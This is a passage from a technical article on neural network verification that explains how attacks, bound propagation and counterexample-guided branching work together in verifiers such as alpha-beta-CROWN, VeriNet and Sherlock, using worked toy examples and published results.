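The first bounding pass can also settle a query cheaply, so it competes with the attack for first place. Suppose it takes b seconds and proves a share p of all queries. If the attack goes first, bounding is needed only on the queries where the attack fails, and the two stages take

a + (1 − qr)b

seconds on average. If bounding goes first, they take b + (1 − p)a seconds. No query can be both violated and proved safe, so the two orders leave exactly the same queries for branch and bound. Attacking first is faster when

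qr/a > p/b.

The method that settles more queries per second should go first. With qr = 0.27, a = 2, p = 0.4 and b = 0.5, bounding settles 0.8 queries per second and the attack settles 0.135. Bounding first takes 1.7 seconds per query on average, and attacking first takes about 2.4.

An example in the MathWorks documentation tests a handwritten-digit classifier on 20 images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.01. It uses up to 100 PGD restarts and one kind of bound propagation, without branch and bound. Of the 20 queries, 13 are violated, four are verified and three remain unproven. Bound propagation alone cannot produce a counterexample, so the attack must have found the 13 violations. For these images, attacking first is faster unless the attack takes more than 13/4 = 3.25 times as long as the bounding pass.

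That ratio depends on which bounds the verifier uses. The verifier needs bounds for the neurons in earlier layers as well as the backward pass for the margin. It can tighten the result by adjusting the slopes of the lines that bound each unstable ReLU, and MathWorks gives a default of 100 iterations for this. Even the first pass can therefore take as much computation as a short attack.

The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN chose a different order for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Their published settings for the 2023 competition, reproduced in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, change the attack order from "before" to "after", switch off the separate bounding pass, and split the input box, with up to 1,000 subproblems per batch. After 20 seconds the verifier switches to slower but tighter bounds. The attack during input splitting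 starts after 80 seconds, and the number of restarts is 10,000 instead of the default 64.

Input splitting works well on these small networks, so it can finish many safe queries before an attack would have been useful. This leaves the larger attack budget for the remaining queries. A brief initial attack would also be reasonable, since random sampling finds some ACAS Xu violations almost immediately.

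Running both stages before branch and bound usually matters more than which one runs first. In the numerical example above, the better order saves about 0.7 seconds per query, while a single query that goes to branch and bound can take several minutes.

### The queries that remain

The first attack changes the mix of queries that the verifier receives. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.9, the attack settles 27% of all queries. Another 3% are violated but missed by the attack, and the other 70% are safe. When the attack fails, the probability that the query is safe therefore rises from 70% to about 96%, which is a good reason to spend the next stage mainly on trying to prove the property.

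The violated queries that remain are also harder than average, because they tend to have narrow violations or misleading gradients. A verifier may have to split the problem many times before it finds a violation, and attacks on the subproblems may fail for the same reasons as the first attack.

This selection effect makes it easy to overestimate the saving. Suppose the verifier would take 60 seconds on each violated query that the attack settles and 600 seconds on each one it misses. With r = 0.9, the average over all violated queries is 114 seconds. Using 114 for v in the formula gives a saving of 28.8 seconds per query, but the correct value is still 14.2, because the attack saves no verifier time on the queries it misses.

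It also limits the value of a second attack. Suppose another 2-second attack would find a violation in 10% of the violated queries that the first one missed. It would settle about 0.4% of the queries it ran on, so it would reduce the total time only if each success saved more than 487 seconds of verification. That is impossible with a time limit of 360 seconds, but a second attack could be worthwhile with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

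Wang and colleagues' results show how many images can remain undecided after both an attack and a verifier have run. They tested several image classifiers on 1,000 images each and used the PGD attack to find an upper limit on the share of images on which each classifier could be robust.

| Network | Correct and not broken by PGD | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 8 × 100 | 82.0% | 62.0% | 20.0% |
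| MNIST, small convolutional | 73.2% | 72.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 55.0% | 51.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 24.8% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

The attack and the verifier together settled every query on the residual network but left one image in five undecided on the fully connected MNIST network. The undecided queries include any violations that PGD missed and safe queries that the verifier failed to prove, and the percentages don't show how many there are of each.

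Selection also affects published running times. In a comparison on seven other networks, Wang and colleagues excluded images that a 200-step PGD attack could break. The reported times therefore cover only queries that survived the attack, and may differ from the verifiers' average time on all queries.

### A verifier that relies on separate attacks

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for which an initial attack is particularly useful. The verifier checks whether a classifier's output stays the same when at most ε pixels of an image change by any amount. This is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels.

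FocusBranch groups these combinations and bounds the margin for each whole group. If the bound is inconclusive, FocusBranch splits the group, for example by fixing the position of one more changed pixel. If it has fixed all ε positions and still has no proof, it passes the remaining problem to a mixed-integer solver, an exact optimiser that can return a violating image.

This search order is good for proofs but slow to reveal violations. FocusBranch works breadth-first so it can bound many groups together on a graphics processor. Bounding can never rule out a group that contains a violation. The solver searches only groups with all positions fixed, and breadth-first search reaches those last. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this can delay counterexamples and recommend running other tools first to look for them.

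In their experiments, they did this with σ-zero, an attack that tries to change as few input values as possible. For each MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image, they recorded the fewest pixels changed in any adversarial example they had, then skipped every query that allowed at least that many changes. On one network with 512 neurons that classified all 100 test images correctly, this removed 10 images at ε = 3, 28 at ε = 4, 43 at ε = 5 and 54 at ε = 6.

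Recording the smallest number of changed pixels also means one attack can resolve several queries. For example, an adversarial image with four changed pixels is a counterexample for ε = 4, 5 and 6. The same applies to other perturbations when a user wants to test one image at several radii.

Removing the 43 images at ε = 5 could have saved up to 21.5 hours, if FocusBranch would otherwise have run to its 1,800-second limit on each of them without an answer. The actual saving may be smaller, since the solver might have found some of the violations earlier.

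An outside attack must search the same set of allowed inputs as the verifier. A colour pixel has three values, and σ-zero counts a change to each value separately, while FocusBranch counts any change to the pixel as one. Deng and colleagues therefore did not use σ-zero on their CIFAR-10 network and took known adversarial examples from earlier work.

The success rate depends on whether the skipped images are counted. On the 512-neuron network at ε = 5, FocusBranch proved 52 of the 57 remaining queries, which is 91% of those queries and 52% of the original 100 images. The first percentage measures the verifier's performance on plausible candidates, and the second measures how many images are certified.

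### Running both searches at once

A verifier can also run the attack and the proof search in parallel, stopping both as soon as either produces an answer. If each has its own processor, attacking a safe network still uses a processor but does not delay the proof.

On a single processor, the two searches can take turns. If they get equal time, the first answer takes at most twice as long as the faster search would take alone, plus switching overhead. Suppose a failed attack takes 2 seconds and a proof takes 1 second. Running the attack first gives an answer after 3 seconds, while taking turns gives one after about 2. But if the attack would find a violation after 1 second, taking turns delays it to about 2 seconds.

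Alternating between the attack and the proof search is most useful when the user does not know whether most queries are safe or violated. It makes little difference for long proofs, because a 2-second attack adds the same 2 seconds whether it runs first or alongside the proof. The two searches may also compete for memory, since both run faster on a graphics processor with large batches.

A verifier can also save time by stopping early on queries it is unlikely to finish. The version of OVAL that De Palma and colleagues used stops before its 1,800-second limit if a timeout seems likely. This leaves more time for other queries, but OVAL can also stop before finding a counterexample that the first attack missed.

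## Counterexamples proposed by the proof search

When the first attack fails, the verifier starts computing lower bounds. Each bound is the minimum of the relaxed margin. If it is negative, the input where the minimum occurs is a natural candidate counterexample. Running the original network once on that input shows whether the candidate is real or spurious.

### A candidate from the root of the example

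The unsafe example network has the margin

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4 ReLU(x + 1) − 2.4 ReLU(x − 0.2) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.6),

with x between −1 and 1. The first ReLU is stable and equals x + 1. The second has a negative coefficient, so a lower bound on the margin needs a line above it. Its input runs from −1.2 to 0.8, and the upper edge of its triangle is 0.8(x + 1)/2 = 0.4(x + 1). The third has a positive coefficient and needs a line below it, for which zero is the simplest choice. Substituting both lines gives

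f(x) ≥ 0.2 + 0.4(x + 1) − 0.96(x + 1) = 0.2 − 0.56(x + 1).

The right-hand side falls as x grows, so its minimum is −0.92, at x = 1. This bound is too low to prove that the margin is positive, but it gives x = 1 as a candidate counterexample. The real margin there is 0.68, so the candidate is spurious.

The relaxed and real margins at x = 1 differ by 1.6. The upper line for ReLU(x − 0.2) is exact at this point, so the whole difference comes from ReLU(x − 0.6), which outputs 0.4 where the relaxation gives zero. A verifier can use this information to choose its next split.

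### Three ways to obtain a candidate

A verifier that solves a linear program gets a candidate counterexample directly from the solution, which assigns a value to each network input and each ReLU output. The verifier keeps only the inputs and runs the real network on them, because the solution may contain ReLU values that the network cannot produce. In the example, the full triangle requires the third ReLU's output to be at least zero and at least x − 0.6. The relaxed margin then reaches its minimum of −0.696 at x = 0.6. The real margin there is −0.12, so the candidate is a real counterexample and the search ends at the root.

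However, linear programs are slow to solve on larger networks. Bunel and colleagues report that each one took more than 2 seconds on an image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, compared with 0.17 seconds on a smaller version with 1,226.

The second method is almost free. A verifier that uses bound propagation already minimises its linear lower bound a·x + b at a corner of the input box, and it can take that corner as the candidate:

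xₖ = lₖ if aₖ ≥ 0,  xₖ = uₖ if aₖ < 0,

where lₖ and uₖ are the ends of the range of coordinate k. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, chose this method for a version of alpha-beta-CROWN. They argue that linear programming solvers, which typically run on the CPU, would hold up a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

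For a box of radius ε around x₀, the corner is x₀ − ε·sign(a), except in coordinates with a zero coefficient. This is the same step as in the fast gradient sign method, with the coefficients of the relaxation in place of the gradient. Because these coefficients come from bounds that hold on the whole box, rather than from the slope at one input, the corner can lie beyond a peak that stops a gradient search. In the example, PGD from x = 0 moves left and gets stuck, but the corner rule proposes x = 1, on the other side of the peak.

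The corner rule can't propose an input inside the box, and the candidate it returns depends on the choice of lower lines. The lower line for an unstable ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0.2 for the third ReLU, the bound becomes −0.84 + 0.24x, and the candidate moves to x = −1. A tighter bound doesn't always give a better candidate. A slope of 0.14 gives the best bound this method can reach, −0.696, which equals the linear program's bound, but the bound is then constant in x, so every input minimises it and the rule returns x = −1 by default.

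The third method takes gradient steps from a spurious candidate. From x = 1, where the slope is 2, PGD with steps of 0.1 moves left and reaches the violation at x = 0.6 after four steps, but it makes no progress from x = −1.

| Source of the candidate | x | Relaxed margin | Real margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program over the triangles | 0.6 | −0.696 | −0.12 | real |
| Corner, lower slope 0 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.68 | spurious |
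| Corner, lower slope 0.2 | −1 | −1.08 | 0.2 | spurious |
| Corner x = 1, then four gradient steps | 0.6 | not needed | −0.12 | real |

On the safe companion network, every margin in the table is 0.2 higher. The linear program still proposes x = 0.6, but the real margin there is 0.08, so the candidate is spurious, like every candidate on a safe network.

### Upper bounds from candidates

A spurious candidate still gives an upper bound on the minimum margin. After the root calculation, the lower and upper bounds on the minimum are −0.92 and 0.68. The gradient steps from x = 1 lower the upper bound to −0.12, which is the true minimum.

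How useful a candidate counterexample is depends on the question. To find the exact minimum, the algorithm of Bunel and colleagues discards every subproblem whose lower bound is above the best upper bound so far. To decide only whether the property holds, it starts with an upper bound of zero, so a candidate with a negative margin ends the search and one with a margin of 0.68 has no effect. Alpha-beta-CROWN can also minimise a function instead of verifying a property. Li and colleagues explain that PGD then supplies an upper bound on each subproblem, and the gap between the best upper bound and the smallest remaining lower bound shows how close the answer is to optimal.

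Not every verifier checks candidate counterexamples during the search. Bunel and colleagues point out that Planet returns a counterexample only after it has fixed every ReLU as on or off. Reluplex instead tries to repair a spurious assignment one constraint at a time. In the toy network from the first section, the output y = −a − b must stay above −5. Reluplex starts with all values at zero and sets a = 1 and b = 4, which gives y = −5. It then changes the input of the second ReLU to 4 to match its output, and sets x₁ = x₂ = −2 to match that input. The first ReLU now has input −4 and output 1, so it must be repaired too. A forward pass on (−2, −2) would show that the real output is −4, which satisfies the property. Because this network is safe, the repairs can never succeed, and Reluplex eventually has to split or prove that no solution exists.

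### Sherlock: local descent and global search

Sherlock, a tool that computes the range of a network's output, alternates between a local search that takes little computation and a global search that takes a lot. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes the search for the maximum.

1. Pick an allowed input and run the network on it.
2. Descend from this input until the output stops falling. Call the value reached v.
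3. Ask an integer-programming solver for any allowed input with an output of at most v − δ, where δ is a fixed tolerance.
4. If the solver finds one, return to step 2 from there. If none exists, v − δ is a lower bound on the minimum, and v is within δ of the minimum.

Each successful global search lowers the value by at least δ, so the procedure always terminates.

Sherlock's local search uses the network's linearity wherever the activation pattern stays the same. It computes the gradient, writes down the inequalities that keep every ReLU in its current state, and solves a linear program for the best input in that region. This replaces many small gradient steps and removes the need to choose a step size. The solution usually lies on the edge of the region, so a small random change moves the search into a neighbouring one.

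For the global search, Sherlock describes each ReLU exactly, using a variable t that must be 0 or 1. With input z, output r and a large constant M, the constraints are

r ≥ z,  r ≥ 0,  r ≤ z + Mt,  r ≤ M(1 − t).

Setting t = 0 forces r = z, and setting t = 1 forces r = 0. Every solution therefore describes a real run of the network, so the output that the global search reports for an input is correct apart from rounding error. The solver uses relaxations internally, where t may be a fraction, but it keeps branching until every t is 0 or 1. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the new input lies in a different linear segment from the one where the local search ended.

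Suppose Sherlock starts at x = 0 on the unsafe example network with δ = 0.05. The local search ends at x = −1 with a margin of 0.2, so the solver looks for an input with a margin of at most 0.15. Only inputs between 0.465 and 0.735 qualify, and the local search reaches the violation at x = 0.6 from any of them. On the safe network, the same path ends at a margin of 0.08. The solver then finds no input with a margin of 0.03 or less, which proves the property. But with δ = 0.1, the last global search would only rule out margins of −0.02 or less, which would not prove the property. A tool that only needs to decide whether the property holds can avoid this problem by having the solver search directly for a margin of at most zero.

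Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on 16 networks with 100 to 6,845 neurons. They compared it with giving the whole problem to the same integer-programming solver, Gurobi, without local search. On a single core, Gurobi alone was faster on eight of the ten smallest networks, although most of these took either method only seconds. Sherlock was faster on all six of the largest:

| Neurons | Sherlock | Gurobi alone |
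|---|---|---|
| 1,527 | 56 seconds | 131 seconds |
| 2,292 | 8 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 2,340 | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 3,057 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 15 hours |
| 3,822 | 5 hours 57 minutes | timed out |
| 6,845 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | timed out |

On the largest network, the first local search found the optimum, and a linear relaxation confirmed it without any branching. On the network with 3,057 neurons, Sherlock explored about 15,000 nodes of the solver's search tree, compared with 150,000 for Gurobi alone. Local search saves time when it takes less time than exploring the nodes it eliminates. Gurobi alone spent about 0.36 seconds per node on this network, so the extra 135,000 nodes took hours to explore.

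All 16 networks have only two to four inputs, so these speed-ups may not carry over to image classifiers. An earlier version of the work, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), includes random networks with up to ten inputs. With ten inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons each, Sherlock finished on 91 of 100 networks within 20 minutes, taking 22 iterations on average and 407 at most. With 50 neurons per layer and half the weights nonzero, it finished on none.

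The earlier version also has a small demonstration on handwritten digits. Local search alone found changes to selected pixels that made the network label a 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2. For an image of a 5, Sherlock proved that no allowed change to a 5 × 10 pixel block in one corner could alter the label. The score for 5 stayed above 9.6, and no other score exceeded 5.8.

### VeriNet: gradient search from the relaxation's solution

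*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) presents VeriNet, which starts attacks from spurious candidates. VeriNet first computes linear bounds on the outputs in terms of the inputs alone. For each wrong label, a linear programming solver then looks for an allowed input at which these bounds do not rule out that label. If no such input exists for any wrong label, the network is safe.

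Otherwise, VeriNet runs the network on each input the solver has found. If an input is spurious, VeriNet starts a gradient search from it, minimising the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. The search uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. After each step, VeriNet moves the input back into the allowed box and tests whether it is a counterexample. The search stops after a fixed number of steps or when the score difference has almost stopped changing. If it has found no counterexample by then, VeriNet splits a neuron and repeats the process on both subproblems. If the solver has ruled out a wrong label, VeriNet ignores that label in all later splits of the same subproblem.

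The solver can return any input that the bounds allow to be a violation, not necessarily the worst one. In the example, the bound 0.2 − 0.56(x + 1) is zero or negative for every x from about −0.64 to 1. A solver could return x = 0, from which a gradient search moves away from the violation. A solver asked for the minimum would return x = 1 and succeed. VeriNet's own lower lines have the same slope as its upper lines (the slope 0.2 case in the table of candidates). The bound is then negative everywhere and its minimum is at x = −1, so the solver's answer does little to locate the violation.

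The method nevertheless worked very well in experiments on fully connected MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs. Henriksen and Lomuscio ran VeriNet and an older verifier, Neurify, on 1,350 queries with a limit of one hour each. They excluded six queries because Neurify did not stop at the limit. Of the rest, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe, and both tools timed out on 81. VeriNet found a counterexample for each unsafe query in less than a second, and had to branch for only one of them. Neurify timed out on several unsafe queries and, if each timeout counts as an hour, took about 4,000 times as long as VeriNet in total on the unsafe queries.

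Henriksen and Lomuscio credit almost all of this speed-up to the local search, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the gradient search from that of its starting point. An ordinary PGD attack with random restarts might have found many of the same counterexamples. A fair test of the relaxation's contribution would run the same search from random inputs.

The advantage was smaller on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. With 50 images and pixel changes of up to 15, VeriNet found 19 counterexamples and Neurify 12, and neither proved any image safe. On a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, the results depended strongly on the radius:

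| Largest pixel change | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

At the two largest radii, VeriNet's relaxation was too loose for any proof, but the gradient search still found violations because it evaluates the real network and does not need a tight bound.

### Attacking each subproblem in alpha-beta-CROWN

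When alpha-beta-CROWN splits the input box, it also attacks the smaller boxes. Li and colleagues explain that counterexamples may be easier to find in these boxes than in the original.

In the unsafe example, violations fill 6% of the full range from −1 to 1, and 40% of random starts lead PGD to one. The first split, at x = 0, produces a safe left half and a right half where violations fill 12% of the box and 80% of starts succeed. Splitting the right half at 0.5 leaves all the violations between 0.5 and 1, where they fill 24% of the box. Every start in this box leads to a violation if the steps are small enough, because the proof search has removed the region where starts led PGD away from the violations.

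This benefit is largest for networks with few inputs. In the ACAS Xu settings described earlier, the attack starts only after 80 seconds, when the verifier has divided the box many times. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely makes the attack easier, and verifiers usually split neurons instead.

A neuron split adds a constraint on a ReLU's input but may leave the input box unchanged. The corner rule can then propose an input that breaks this constraint and so belongs to a different subproblem. If the real network violates the property at that input, it is still a counterexample because it is in the original allowed set. If not, its margin is an upper bound for the whole query but not for the subproblem that produced it. The version of alpha-beta-CROWN by Li, Song and Li checks one such corner each time a bound fails to prove the property, and uses those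 that are not counterexamples to choose the next split.

### Why deeper candidates tend to be real

Let R(x) be the lowest margin that the relaxation allows at input x, and let E be the largest difference between f(x) and R(x) within a subproblem. Suppose the subproblem contains a violation with margin −m. The candidate x* minimises R, so R(x*) is at most −m, and its real margin satisfies

f(x*) ≤ R(x*) + E ≤ E − m.

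The candidate must be real once E is no larger than m. In a safe subproblem whose smallest margin is m, the lower bound becomes positive once E is less than m, so no candidate remains to be checked. Reducing E eliminates spurious candidates in both cases.

Splitting reduces E because it narrows the range of each ReLU's input. For an unstable ReLU with input between l and u, the gap between the upper line and the true output is largest at zero, where it equals −lu/(u − l). For ReLU(x − 0.2) at the root of the example, this maximum gap is 0.48. Splitting on the third ReLU gives a subproblem with x ≤ 0.6, where the maximum gap falls to 0.3 and the third ReLU needs no relaxation. The linear bound becomes 0.2 − 0.2(x + 1), with a minimum of −0.12 at x = 0.6. The real margin there is also −0.12, so after one split the corner rule's candidate is a real counterexample. This happened well before E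 fell below m, because the relaxation only has to be accurate at the candidate.

The proof search may need many more splits when a violation is shallow. The counterexamples planted by Zhou and colleagues have margins only slightly below zero, so E must become very small before the inequality guarantees that a candidate is a real counterexample.

Once a subproblem fixes every ReLU as on or off, the relaxation is exact and E is zero. This holds even where a ReLU's input is zero, because both states then give the same output. Therefore, if the linear program's minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a real counterexample.

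This guarantee holds only if the solver enforces the split constraints. In the example, fixing all three ReLUs as on gives the margin 2x − 1.32, which is correct only for x ≥ 0.6. A corner rule applied to the whole box would select x = −1, with a relaxed margin of −3.32, although the real margin there is 0.2. With the constraint, the minimum is −0.12 at x = 0.6, and the candidate is a real counterexample.

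The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. VeriNet returns "underflow" if it has split every neuron and rounding errors still prevent an answer.

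## Using a failed counterexample to choose the next split

When a candidate counterexample is spurious, the verifier's bound is still inconclusive, so it has to split. A large network can have thousands of unstable neurons, and which one the verifier splits strongly affects how many subproblems the search creates. The spurious candidate can guide this choice because the relaxation and the real network disagree on that input.

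Counterexample-guided branching uses a spurious counterexample from the relaxation to choose the next split. Attack-guided branching instead uses the input with the lowest margin that an attack on the real network has found. Most verifiers score every neuron from its range and its weights, without using any particular input.

### Scoring neurons without a candidate

The simplest rule splits whatever has the widest range. It needs almost no computation, but it ignores how much the neuron affects the margin.

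BaBSR, the ReLU-splitting rule that Bunel and colleagues developed, estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound. Take a ReLU whose input lies between l and u and includes a constant term b, and let A be the coefficient of its output in the backward pass. Write ρ = u/(u − l) for the slope of the upper line and h = −lu/(u − l) for the largest gap between that line and the ReLU. The score is

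| min(−ρAb, (1 − ρ)Ab) + h · max(−A, 0) |.

The first term estimates how a split changes the contribution of the constant b. The second is the largest error of the upper line, and it counts only if A is negative, because the lower bound uses the upper line only in that case. One backward pass scores every neuron. In the unsafe example network, ReLU(x − 0.2) scores 0.96 and ReLU(x − 0.6) scores 1.92, so BaBSR splits ReLU(x − 0.6). The width rule gives a tie, since both neurons' inputs have a range of width 2.

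A verifier could avoid estimates by computing the bounds that result from every possible split, a method optimisation researchers call full strong branching. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes this as impractical for neural networks because there are too many splits. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in alpha-beta-CROWN, instead shortlists neurons with BaBSR and computes new bounds only for those.

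*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates splits two levels deep for the first few branching decisions, because splitting a neuron that looks promising now may lead to poor progress later. On safe queries that needed branching, alpha-beta-CROWN was 15% to 24% faster on average with lookahead than with FSB, depending on the network. In Marabou, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number of solved queries on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235.

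Under all these rules, the verifier splits because it found a spurious counterexample, but it doesn't use the counterexample to choose where to split. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called SABRE to check that similar inputs always give similar outputs. SABRE also splits in response to a spurious counterexample, but chooses the neuron by estimated improvement.

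Some rules use information from the failed bound. According to *When to Trust AI* (2023), Reluplex splits the ReLUs whose constraints its trial assignments violate most often. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a second neural network to imitate strong branching, using the solution of the relaxed problem as part of its input. Verification with this network needed about half as many branches as with the best hand-designed rule. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* uses constraints that link several neurons, and scores each neuron by its weight in the constraints that limit the bound. With this rule, the verifier proved a CIFAR-10 residual network robust on 51 of 100 images, compared with 47 for BaBSR and 45 for FSB.

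### The argument for splitting at the failed point

The case for counterexample-guided branching has three premises.

1. At a spurious candidate, the relaxed margin is too low, and the verifier can trace the error to particular neurons.
2. Splitting one of these neurons removes its error and so raises the relaxed margin at the candidate.
3. The lower bound is the relaxed margin at its lowest point, which is the candidate, so raising the relaxed margin there raises the bound.

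If all three hold, the verifier should split the neuron that contributes the most error at the candidate.

For bound propagation, the first premise holds exactly. The backward pass replaces each unstable ReLU's output with a line. If the output has coefficient A, this lowers the margin by |A| times the gap between the ReLU and the line. The linear layers add no error. At a candidate x*, the total is therefore

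real margin − relaxed margin = sum over unstable neurons of |A| × gap,

where the verifier measures each gap at the neuron's real input when the network runs on x*. In the unsafe example with the lower line at zero, this gives the error of 1.6 found earlier at x = 1, all of it from ReLU(x − 0.6).

The second premise usually holds, and the example shows what happens when a verifier does not use it. Splitting ReLU(x − 0.2) leaves x = 1 in the subproblem x ≥ 0.2. The lower line for ReLU(x − 0.6) is still zero, so the relaxed margin at x = 1 stays at −0.92 and the bound cannot exceed it. The verifier proves the other half safe but gets the same spurious candidate again. Splitting ReLU(x − 0.6) instead removes the error and leads to the real counterexample at x = 0.6, as shown earlier.

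| Network | ReLU split | Bound on the left part | Bound on the right part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | x − 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.12 | real counterexample at x = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | x − 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.92 | spurious candidate at x = 1 again |
| Safe | x − 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | proved |
| Safe | x − 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.72 | spurious candidate at x = 1 again |

On the safe network, splitting ReLU(x − 0.6) completes the proof with three bound computations, one at the root and one for each part. Splitting ReLU(x − 0.2) first takes five, because the verifier must then split ReLU(x − 0.6) as well.

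The best split also depends on the relaxation. With the full triangle, the candidate is x = 0.6, where ReLU(x − 0.6) has no error and ReLU(x − 0.2) contributes 2.4 × 0.24 = 0.576. By the same argument, the split should now be on ReLU(x − 0.2), and this is enough to prove the safe network, as in the earlier run.

The second premise has exceptions. A split narrows the ranges of other neurons, and the verifier then draws new lines for them. Davis and colleagues note that in alpha-beta-CROWN, these new lines can loosen some bounds, so removing one neuron's error may increase another's.

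The third premise is the weakest. Raising the relaxed margin at the candidate raises the bound only as far as the next-lowest point. Suppose the relaxed margin is −0.92 at the candidate because of one neuron, and −0.90 at a distant input because of another. Correcting the first neuron raises the bound by only 0.02. A split also creates two subproblems, and a proof has to cover both, but the candidate normally belongs to only one. Davis and colleagues address this in Marabou by scoring each split as pq/(p + q + 1), where p and q are the numbers of neurons it stabilises in the two subproblems. A split that stabilises five neurons in each scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8.

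The objection is less serious for inputs near the candidate. The gap between a ReLU and its line never changes faster than the neuron's input does. If the gap is 2 at the candidate, it stays positive wherever the neuron's input differs by less than 2, so the split corrects those inputs too. It may still do little for distant inputs that are almost as bad as the candidate.

### Refining a whole region of failures

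Another way to address the objection is to use every input at which the relaxation allows a violation, instead of only the worst one. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this without splitting. Its tool, DeepSRGR, adds the condition "the margin is zero or negative" to the relaxation's constraints, then solves linear programs to find the range of each input and each unstable neuron under that condition. The narrower ranges give tighter lines, and the tool repeats the process. If the constraints become contradictory, no violation exists.

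Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is unstable, with an input between −2 and 2. Its upper line gives the lower bound 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, which has a minimum of −0.5 at (−1, −1). A violation can occur only where this bound is zero or negative, which requires x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3. In that region, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1/3 and 1. The tighter upper line for this range raises the minimum to 0.25, which proves the property.

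Splitting the neuron also works. At the candidate (−1, −1), its input is 0 and its upper line gives 1, which accounts for the whole difference between the real margin of 0.5 and the bound of −0.5. After the split, each subproblem has a lower bound of 0.5. Splitting requires computing two more bounds, while DeepSRGR solves six linear programs and computes one more bound. DeepSRGR avoids doubling the number of subproblems, but it stops after a fixed number of rounds and is not complete.

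### DRG-BaB and the directional relaxation gap

Li, Song and Li built counterexample-guided branching into alpha-beta-CROWN and named the result DRG-BaB. They modeled it on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method from software and hardware verification. A CEGAR verifier checks a simplified version of a system, tests any counterexample on the real system, and refines the simplification if the counterexample is spurious. In DRG-BaB, the simplified version is the relaxation and the refinement is a neuron split.

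When a bound is inconclusive, DRG-BaB tests the corner candidate described in the previous section. If the candidate is spurious, DRG-BaB scores every unstable neuron at that point. With z* as the neuron's input at the candidate, the directional relaxation gap is

δ = u(z* − l)/(u − l) − ReLU(z*) if A < 0, and δ = 0 if A ≥ 0.

DRG-BaB gives each neuron a score of |A| × δ and splits the neuron with the highest score. For neurons with negative coefficients, the score is exactly the neuron's share of the error at the candidate.

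The rule ignores neurons with positive coefficients because the bound uses their lower lines, which alpha-beta-CROWN can already tighten by adjusting their slopes. The upper line depends only on l and u, so only narrower ranges or a split can improve it. In the unsafe example, after a split on ReLU(x − 0.2), changing the lower slope for ReLU(x − 0.6) from 0 to 0.5 raises the bound for x ≥ 0.2 from −0.92 to the true minimum of −0.12 without another split.

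DRG-BaB's score is zero for both neurons in this example, so it can't be used to choose between them. With one input and one hidden layer, every neuron is at an end of its range at a corner of the input region, and the upper line is exact there. With several inputs, a neuron can be between the ends of its range at a corner, so its score can be nonzero. In Yang and colleagues' network, the unstable neuron scores 1 × 1 = 1.

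### Relaxation coefficients instead of gradients

Li, Song and Li give three reasons for using the relaxation's coefficients instead of the real network's gradient, which also measures how strongly a neuron affects the margin. First, the aim is to improve the bound, and the coefficients describe how the bound depends on each neuron. Second, a ReLU that is off at the candidate passes no gradient, even if its upper line is well above zero there and causes most of the error. Third, the verifier has already computed the coefficients, while the gradient requires another backward pass.

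Their experiments strongly support this choice. On a CIFAR-10 network called Deep, replacing the coefficients with gradients raised the average number of branches from 8 to 310,939 and the average time from 7.1 to 212.1 seconds. On another network, Wide, the number of branches rose from 52,884 to 695,209.

Ignoring the lower lines also helped. The team compared the rule with a version that counts the gap to whichever line the bound uses. On queries that both versions solved, counting only upper lines reduced the average number of branches from 1,334 to 227 on Wide, from 976 to 9 on Deep, and from 43,855 to 578 on Base, a third CIFAR-10 network.

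### The "wide but tight" example

Li, Song and Li use two neurons to show how the width of a range can mislead a verifier. Neuron A's input lies between −2 and 18, and neuron B's between −4 and 4. Both neurons have the same influence on the margin. At the candidate counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0.

| Neuron | Width | Upper line | Line at candidate | ReLU at candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
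| A | 20 | 0.9z + 1.8 | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 0.5z + 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

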